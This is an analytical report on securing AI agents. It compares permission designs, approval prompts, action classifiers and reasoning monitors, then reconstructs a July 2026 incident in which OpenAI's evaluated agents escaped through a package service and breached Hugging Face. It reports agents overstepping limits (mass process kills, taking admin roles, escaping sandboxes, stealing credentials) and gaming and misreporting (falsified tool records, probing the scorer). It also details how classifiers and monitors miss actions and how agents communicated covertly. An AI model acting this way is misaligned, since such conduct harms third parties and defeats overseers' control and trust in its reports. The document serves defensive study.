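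| | Progent | SEAgent | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Shi and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Santos-Grueiro |
| Security tests | AgentDojo (banking, chat, travel and office tasks) and ASB (ten agent scenarios) | AgentDojo and InjecAgent | 17 coding scenarios with forbidden resources within reach |
| Harmful actions, without and with the design | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | AgentDojo: 39.1% and 0%; InjecAgent tool attacks: 7–46% and 0% | 100% and 0% of runs |
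| Success on ordinary tasks | Close to the unprotected agent | API-Bank: 68.3%, against 73.0% unprotected | 161 of 185 coding runs, against 180 with a fixed allowlist |
| Added work | Model calls to draft and update policies; approval for 6% of updates | Policy checks averaging 3–6 milliseconds, plus model calls for memory | One extra turn for each temporary permission |

Progent's headline figures come from a set-up that automatically accepted every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose it to represent a careless user, which makes the result more impressive in one way. But with automatic acceptance the solver's verdict has no effect, so the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o drafted policies and resisted the planted text, and is little evidence about monotonic confinement. The figure was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.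 The 6% is a share of policy updates, so it doesn't measure how often a user would face a request during a working day.

SEAgent's 0% is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different benchmarks, and an agent that refused to write anything would also resist most of AgentDojo's attacks. On a version of API-Bank that put each request into a single round, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two legitimate tasks. With its memory component switched on, average success fell by less than five points, but success on two-tool tasks dropped from 74% to 50%. Tasks that had taken about two seconds also slowed to between three and six. The figure of a few milliseconds for policy checks comes from another test, in which the engine ran without enforcing policies.

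In PORTICO's main tests, the same contract set the permissions and defined what counted as a violation, so finding zero violations shows that the monitor enforced the contract, as Santos-Grueiro says. His revocation test isolates the mechanism better. He gave PORTICO and a second system the same permissions at the same moments, but removed them only in PORTICO. Both systems completed all ten runs. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. This is good evidence that revocation works, but the test did not measure how often agents misuse leftover access.

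On 14 tasks in real code repositories, every set-up, including one with full access, finished all the work without a violation. PORTICO didn't interfere with the work, but there were no violations for it to prevent. Most of the PORTICO runs used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. In a check with newer models on just three tasks each, GPT-5.5 with full access acted outside its task in two runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in none.

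Chu's review of 116 papers found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as false information that sits in an agent's memory for weeks. SEAgent is designed to address this problem. It clears the agent's context after each round, and when it brings back an old item, it also restores the item's links in the graph, so rules can still depend on where the item came from.

### Objections and replies

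Developers can't foresee everything an open-ended task will need, so it helps to let the agent request temporary permissions as it works. In tests of PORTICO, the agent completed 21% of the scoped coding tasks with only its initial permissions and 87% with temporary ones. However, somebody still had to list a file in the contract before the agent could ask for it. In further trials on real repositories, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version that didn't revoke permissions succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed too early or offered no trusted way to renew access, and to models that didn't ask again.

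Progent needs no such list, because a model drafts the expansions as they arise. But somebody then has to judge requests that nobody planned for, often prompted by text a stranger wrote. A contract seems safer for a task whose main steps are known. It would probably get in the way of research or troubleshooting, where a company may do better to give the agent a disposable environment with little in it worth protecting.

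Policies also take effort to write, and people make mistakes in them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticizes Progent's hand-written rules on these grounds. In Ji and colleagues' paper, for example, the rule against prompt injection misspells the label "integrity" as "integrality". The error is presumably only in the printed version, since the tests worked. But in a system that allows any action no rule matches, a misspelling like that could disable a protection without anyone noticing.

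The usual way to reduce the work of writing rules is to reuse them. SEAgent used the same small set of rules on its security benchmarks, after OpenAI's o1 or another model had proposed labels for the tools and people had corrected them. Progent can place an organisation's standing rules above those of the developer and the user, and no rule written for a task can permit what a standing rule forbids. Eight templates cover all 70 of PORTICO's test contracts. Reuse gives reason to expect less work, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two authors would write the same one. Nobody can yet compare the work the rules require with the damage they prevent.

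Tool permissions are harder to apply to browser and computer-use agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule allowing clicks at a certain point on the screen is nearly meaningless, since the button there may be "Save" on one page and "Pay" on the next. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't handle graphical interfaces, and suggest that a future version might restrict which part of the screen an agent can click.

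ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, moves the check to a place where actions have meaning again. However the agent clicks, the browser has to send the website a request, and that request shows whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how ceLLMate applies its policies to these requests, with help from the website's developers, who know what each one does. This looks like the right approach for the web, but it depends on websites taking part, and deriving a policy for web requests from a user's plain-language task is still an open research problem. It also does nothing for a desktop program that works without the network. Deleting a local spreadsheet sends no web request at all.

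### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Each of these designs has its own way of writing rules, so a company can't simply move a policy from one to another. In September 2026, OWASP announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcement points, event tracing and an inventory of an agent's tools and data.

An enforcement point is a place where the agent must wait for a decision, as it does before a tool call in Progent. Event tracing would let an investigator follow an action from the user's request to its effect, even when several agents took part. An inventory of connected tools supports complete mediation, which means checking every action, because nobody can write a rule for a tool they don't know is connected. Chu has published a machine-readable format for such an inventory, called an agent bill of materials, with software to check that an entry is valid.

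OWASP's announcement doesn't include a version number for the standard, a product that implements it, or a test of whether it works. Vendors would have to build the enforcement points into their agents, including for built-in tools that an outside proxy can't monitor, and companies would still have to supply the policies.

Some of the research software is already usable. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents, and attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. Santos-Grueiro has released PORTICO as an MCP server that coding agents can connect to, but he has tested that version only to check that the connection and the permission cycle work. An agent that keeps its ordinary file and shell tools can use them to bypass PORTICO, so whoever installs PORTICO must also remove those tools.

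## Supervising what the agent does: human approval, classifiers and monitors

An agent can do harm with a tool call that every rule permits, because rules can only forbid what somebody thought to describe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An agent that works on the web often has to submit forms, and the request alone may not show whether the form is the right one. To stop a wrong submission, a person or another model has to compare the form with what the user wanted.

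An agent can do harm with access that its job requires. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers managed by Kubernetes) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Narrower credentials might have reduced the damage, but an agent that manages jobs must be able to stop some of them, and an agent that sets up access must be able to grant roles.

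Some machines, such as a Windows computer running Claude Code without a Linux layer, offer no strong sandbox. Anthropic says the model layer has to compensate when limits on the environment aren't available.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent's loop. The harness shows the user the proposed tool call and runs it only if the user agrees. OWASP notes that developers can put this approval step in the tool or in the system that receives the request. The receiving system seems the better place, because the step then still applies if the agent reaches that system another way.

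In figures Anthropic published in May 2026, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may approve this often without being careless, since most commands are safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

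The August post describes a more direct experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

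This decline is approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why testers near the start of a session missed five out of six dangerous commands. They had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they also knew somebody was evaluating them. Developers at work may well do better, but they would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands before approval looked like a dependable control.

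Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, which should reduce fatigue. But the experiment suggests the benefit is limited, because people who had seen few prompts still approved most of the dangerous commands.

Many users switch off approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allow every command that begins with "python". NVIDIA would keep manual approval as a rarely used fallback for cases nobody anticipated.

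Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% to 9% of the agent's turns.

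A person watching an agent can interrupt it when it spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but has little chance of stopping an upload that takes less than a second. Watching and interrupting also become harder as agents write longer commands, or when one person runs several agents at once.

### What a developer can judge and an office worker can't

A user might have to approve `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` before an agent runs it. A developer can see that this deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in the current folder and the folders below it, and probably knows whether any of those files matter. Most office workers can't read the command, so they can only guess or abandon the task. Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts because the product's typical user can read shell commands and already installs software from untrusted sources several times a week.

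Office workers can judge some things better than a developer could. Someone who asks an agent to email sales figures to Carol knows whether Carol should have them, which nobody could tell from the command that sends the email. Human approval can therefore suit office work if the approval prompt shows details such as the recipient, the document or the amount of money. The harness should take these details from the tool call, because an agent influenced by an attacker may describe its action misleadingly.

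### Training and request classifiers

Training changes which actions a model proposes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

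That is a large improvement across two upgrades. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Stating the environment's rules also reduced attempts to go beyond them in Siren, an Anthropic evaluation that counted misuse differently, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of Siren's scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Exame adds that Anthropic warns customers in its documentation for managed agents not to treat model behaviour as a security control, because an agent may try another route when blocked. In the cases Anthropic described in October, Claude had used link-shortening services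 to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

Input classifiers check what the user asks and output classifiers check what the model writes, usually for dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5's safeguards detect certain topics, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set these safeguards to err on the side of caution, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

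These classifiers address misuse better than they address excessive agency. A request to tidy a code repository has no dangerous subject, even if the agent then deletes a colleague's work. A control has to examine the action, the content that prompted it or the agent's reasons for it to catch the deletion.

| Control | When it acts | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | As the model writes | Everything in the context window |
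| Input and output classifiers | Before or during the reply | The user's request and the model's answer |
| Injection probe | Before a tool result reaches the model | The tool result |
| Action review | Before a tool call runs | The proposed action and some of the conversation |
| Reasoning monitor | During the task or afterwards | The model's written reasoning, usually with its actions |
| Human approval | Before a tool call runs | The text of the prompt |

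The person approving an action has one advantage over all the software in the table, which is knowing what they meant by the request.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design with cases from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). Claude listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

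With auto mode on, a probe scans the list of branches the server returns and adds a warning to Claude's context if it finds what looks like a planted instruction. The harness then checks the proposed deletion against the user's permission rules. Reading and searching need no review, nor do edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so a user who once approved all Python commands doesn't accidentally bypass the classifier.

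The deletion matches no remaining rule and goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning. Here it would refuse, because deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides how to proceed, and if no user is present the program stops.

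The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations, because they might contain an argument that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's text would appear. This leaves out some useful information. If Claude proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether Claude got that ID from a query or made it up.

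Delegated tasks need a separate check because Claude's instruction to a subagent takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent receives it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, but at that point the classifier can only add a warning.

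Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed about 17% of the overeager actions. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

Suppose a team's agents issue 10,000 benign commands and 20 overeager ones. The expected results are

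- misses: 20 × 0.17 = 3.4
- overeager commands blocked: 20 × 0.83 = 16.6
- false alarms: 10,000 × 0.004 = 40

About 70% of the blocks would therefore stop harmless commands, despite the low false-alarm rate, because benign commands are so much more common. The fast stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, so it would miss only 1.3 of the overeager commands but block 850 benign ones. The full pipeline's 40 false alarms are tolerable because Claude can usually retry without interrupting anyone. Its misses are more worrying because, if they are independent, the chance of catching all 20 overeager commands is 0.83^20, or about 2%.

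The miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52 (17%). A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or between two and six misses in this example. The 52 cases were actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was a net improvement.

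### Should the classifier replace the person?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Anthropic relied partly on the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so running both checks would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone. This is strong evidence against relying on inattentive approval as a backup. It is weaker evidence about overeager actions, because the vendor chose clearly dangerous commands, while an overeager command tends to look like reasonable problem-solving.

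Anthropic also reviewed real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and a model graded the harm. The pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is more informative about deliberate attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

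Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected in March 2026 that AI-based protection is non-deterministic by nature. He noted that auto mode's default rules let Claude install the packages a project lists, so the mode would not stop an attack through a compromised package. He would rather run agents in a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections.

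Anthropic largely agrees with him about the limits. It describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a new user who changes nothing now gets the classifier without the sandbox, contrary to Anthropic's advice.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

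Codex runs in a sandbox by default, and its Auto-review mode uses a second agent only when the main agent tries to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same file and network limits, and the mode changes only who reviews the action. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent may treat an approval step as one more obstacle because its job is to finish the task. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

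In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected actions that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The latter rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI says most of the missed cases weren't serious. These results don't show whether Auto-review is better than auto mode, because Anthropic used real overeager actions and OpenAI used synthetic ones.

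OpenAI's usability figure also needs caution. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had already approved. If those users were approving by habit, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence that the actions were safe.

OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, not what happens inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage within the sandbox. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well.

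### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor is a separate model that reads this text, usually together with the tool calls, and looks for warning signs, such as a plan to conceal something or evade a restriction. Depending on the design, it can stop the agent, alert a person or only record a score.

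Anthropic calls action review and reasoning monitoring complementary. If an agent copies a report to a company drive, for example, an action reviewer would probably see nothing wrong, but a reasoning monitor can flag the copy if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it chose that drive because nobody logs access to it. If an agent writes innocent reasoning and then deletes a database, the action reviewer has the better chance of catching it. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read Claude's reasoning, so that Claude can't persuade it, whereas a reasoning monitor is exposed to that risk because it must read the reasoning.

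The method also depends on the model writing down what drives its actions. OpenAI reports that monitorability has declined in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, so reasoning monitors may be less dependable for this model than for earlier ones.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) lists other kinds of monitor, which check a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) or automatically review the code it produces. Code review can find a back door regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning, but only if the reviewer recognises it as one.

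Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring from interventions that block an action. An asynchronous monitor reads records after the event, as OpenAI's monitors did in a retrospective test on the July 2026 incident. Asynchronous monitoring doesn't delay the agent, and people can use its findings to revoke access or repair damage, but it can't undo a theft. OWASP therefore lists monitoring among measures that can limit the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent excessive agency itself.

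Action logs may also fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, which a small, fast model can do. Anthropic expects to need such checks at the start of sessions too, because an injection saved in an agent's memory is reloaded every time the agent starts.

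### Injection tests since May 2026

Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.7 date from May 2026. Opus 4.5 had done much worse on a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Two articles have newer figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a different benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's own tests.

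| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
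| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, IPI | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% on average | – | TechRepublic |

Figures can be compared only if they come from the same test. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 faced different attacks, so Opus 5's 0.2% doesn't mean that it resists injection less well. On the IPI test, Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

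No attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic commissioned an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, to measure what auto mode adds by running 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

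No attack succeeded, but the true success rate could be as high as about 4% if each of the 72 scenarios is counted only once, since repeats of one scenario are not independent attacks. The testers had tuned the attacks against Opus 4.7 beforehand and did not adapt them to auto mode's refusals, as a determined attacker would. The comparison with Codex used versions from July, which OpenAI has since updated.

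### The request that came from the user

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The user's own message had asked Claude to read the file and send its contents, a case that injection tests don't measure. Defences based on intent had no conflict to detect, because they compare the agent's next action with the user's request.

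The other supervisory controls would also have had trouble stopping this. A probe that scans tool results would have missed the instruction because it arrived in the user's message. A reasoning monitor might have detected only that the model was following its user's directions, and an employee who had already agreed to run the prompt would probably have approved each step. Anthropic compares Claude to a human contractor, who would have done the same if given the same script. When staff later discussed the prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that internal agents also read Slack, so they added a marker to the thread that would reveal whether an agent had read it.

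When a malicious request comes from the user, the model has to refuse its own user, and better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't necessarily help it do that. In tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

By August, Anthropic had added a rule to auto mode that the classifier should block the agent from sending code or secrets to an outside party, even when the user asks for it. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule fits the phishing case well, although Anthropic's post reports no test of it on that prompt. The classifier still has to recognise the theft, and a phishing email could tell the employee to switch auto mode off first.

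## Do the boundaries hold? Evidence from the OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have studied many of the agents' transcripts. The incident therefore offers better evidence than most on the questions disputed between supporters of containment and those who put more weight on supervision.

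The two sides disagree about whether a boundary can hold against a model that finds unknown flaws, and about whether supervision would catch whatever gets past it. Both recommend using several layers, but it is also unclear how independently those layers fail. Suppose each of two layers fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.01% of runs. If half of each layer's failures come from a flaw in a shared service, both fail in at least 0.5% of runs, fifty times as often.

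### From a missing file to a breach

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

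The trouble had started two months earlier, in training, when some agents received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note in OpenAI's internal package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service |
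| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brought the service down, and OpenAI investigated and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials online and shared them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code |
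| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after running code on the first worker.

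### What OpenAI meant to isolate

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network separately. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled cache. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents in these evaluations from one another. But many tasks required software packages, so the agents could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could download from the public internet, which gave the agents an indirect route to it.

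The agents were never really isolated from one another inside Artifactory. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login, and the agents used it to leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared login when it rebuilt the service in July. Two days later, agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names, because they could create folders without logging in.

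The filter on direct internet connections seems to have worked. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

The rebuild also shows how briefly a patch can keep agents contained. OpenAI blocked the known route to administrator access and brought the new Artifactory online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet by exploiting a different flaw.

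### How many of the flaws were unknown?

Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog credits OpenAI in its release notes with finding eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. OpenAI says several of the flaws its agents used were previously unknown, so even a customer who had installed every available update would have been exposed. This supports the view that a boundary can't depend on someone having already found all its flaws.

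Other weaknesses were ordinary. The shared login and the folders that anyone could create were configuration choices. On 19 July, agents took over a machine in OpenAI's research environment through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. The Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset.

The chief executive of the software company Coder argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the escape shows more about a badly built sandbox than about the models. This is partly right. If OpenAI had filled Artifactory with packages in advance and cut off its internet access, the unknown flaws in Artifactory would have been much less useful to the agents. But the argument is too simple, because better settings alone would not have removed those flaws.

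Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes a container benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in which frontier models escaped through common configuration mistakes but did not manage kernel-level exploits. OpenAI's agents did manage one, although they adapted it from an exploit somebody else had published.

### The supervision that was missing

OpenAI ran the evaluation without most of its production safeguards. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also ran without the production system prompts or Codex's Auto-review. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, not these evaluations.

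Turning off the classifiers made sense, since they would have blocked the tasks. It is less clear why the test required leaving out the reasoning monitors, since a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change how well a model performs.

That left conventional security monitoring, which had detected some of the agents' earlier activity but did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. These came from agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems.

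Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept credentials. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that the companies were dealing with the same incident.

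By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and OpenAI's supervision had not ended it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed these agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

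### Would the production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI tested its safeguards against the incident afterwards and reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also ran Auto-review on some of the recorded runs and found that the safeguard would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new evaluation, using the production harness and system prompt could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

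OpenAI produced all of these results about its own safeguards, and it describes some of them as preliminary. It is also unclear which harness produced the hundredfold drop. OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's harness in the blog post and in one passage of the technical report, but in another passage it credits the harness used in Codex with a drop to less than 1% of the baseline. These could be two experiments, or one experiment mislabeled in one place.

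OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested in the new evaluation either. It may not have been the persistent research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated that model, even for its own researchers. A system prompt that restrains one model might restrain another much less.

Even a real hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. About 700 agents joined it, so if the reduction had applied evenly, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the credentials and share them. But the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries, so seven might have failed. OpenAI's figure can't settle this because it measures how often agents try to compromise infrastructure, not whether they succeed together.

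The claim about the monitors depends on hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed old runs, it improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, an improvement the monitor would not have had in July. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters for an evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents. An alert might not have stopped the agents anyway, since in June OpenAI's on-call staff had investigated an alert about these evaluations and let the run continue.

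### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July onwards. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

The investigators were not tasked with testing safeguards, so they neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's retrospective results. They think the missing cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But those classifiers would have blocked ExploitGym too, so this is weak evidence about whether supervision can catch an agent that goes too far during permitted work.

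The transcripts provide stronger support for monitoring agents' reasoning. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, or unethical, and then joined in anyway. Many looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. That reasoning contained plenty for a monitor to flag, though later models may not write so openly.

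OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Many could already work out their flags, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's blog post also says that this belief led many agents to continue, and that the scorer made no such check. Protecting the answers better would therefore have left much of the motive in place.

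A more important difference concerns the records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. These transcripts showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but if OpenAI's monitors read the same records as the investigators, its statement is too strong.

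The investigation has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

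### One service behind several layers

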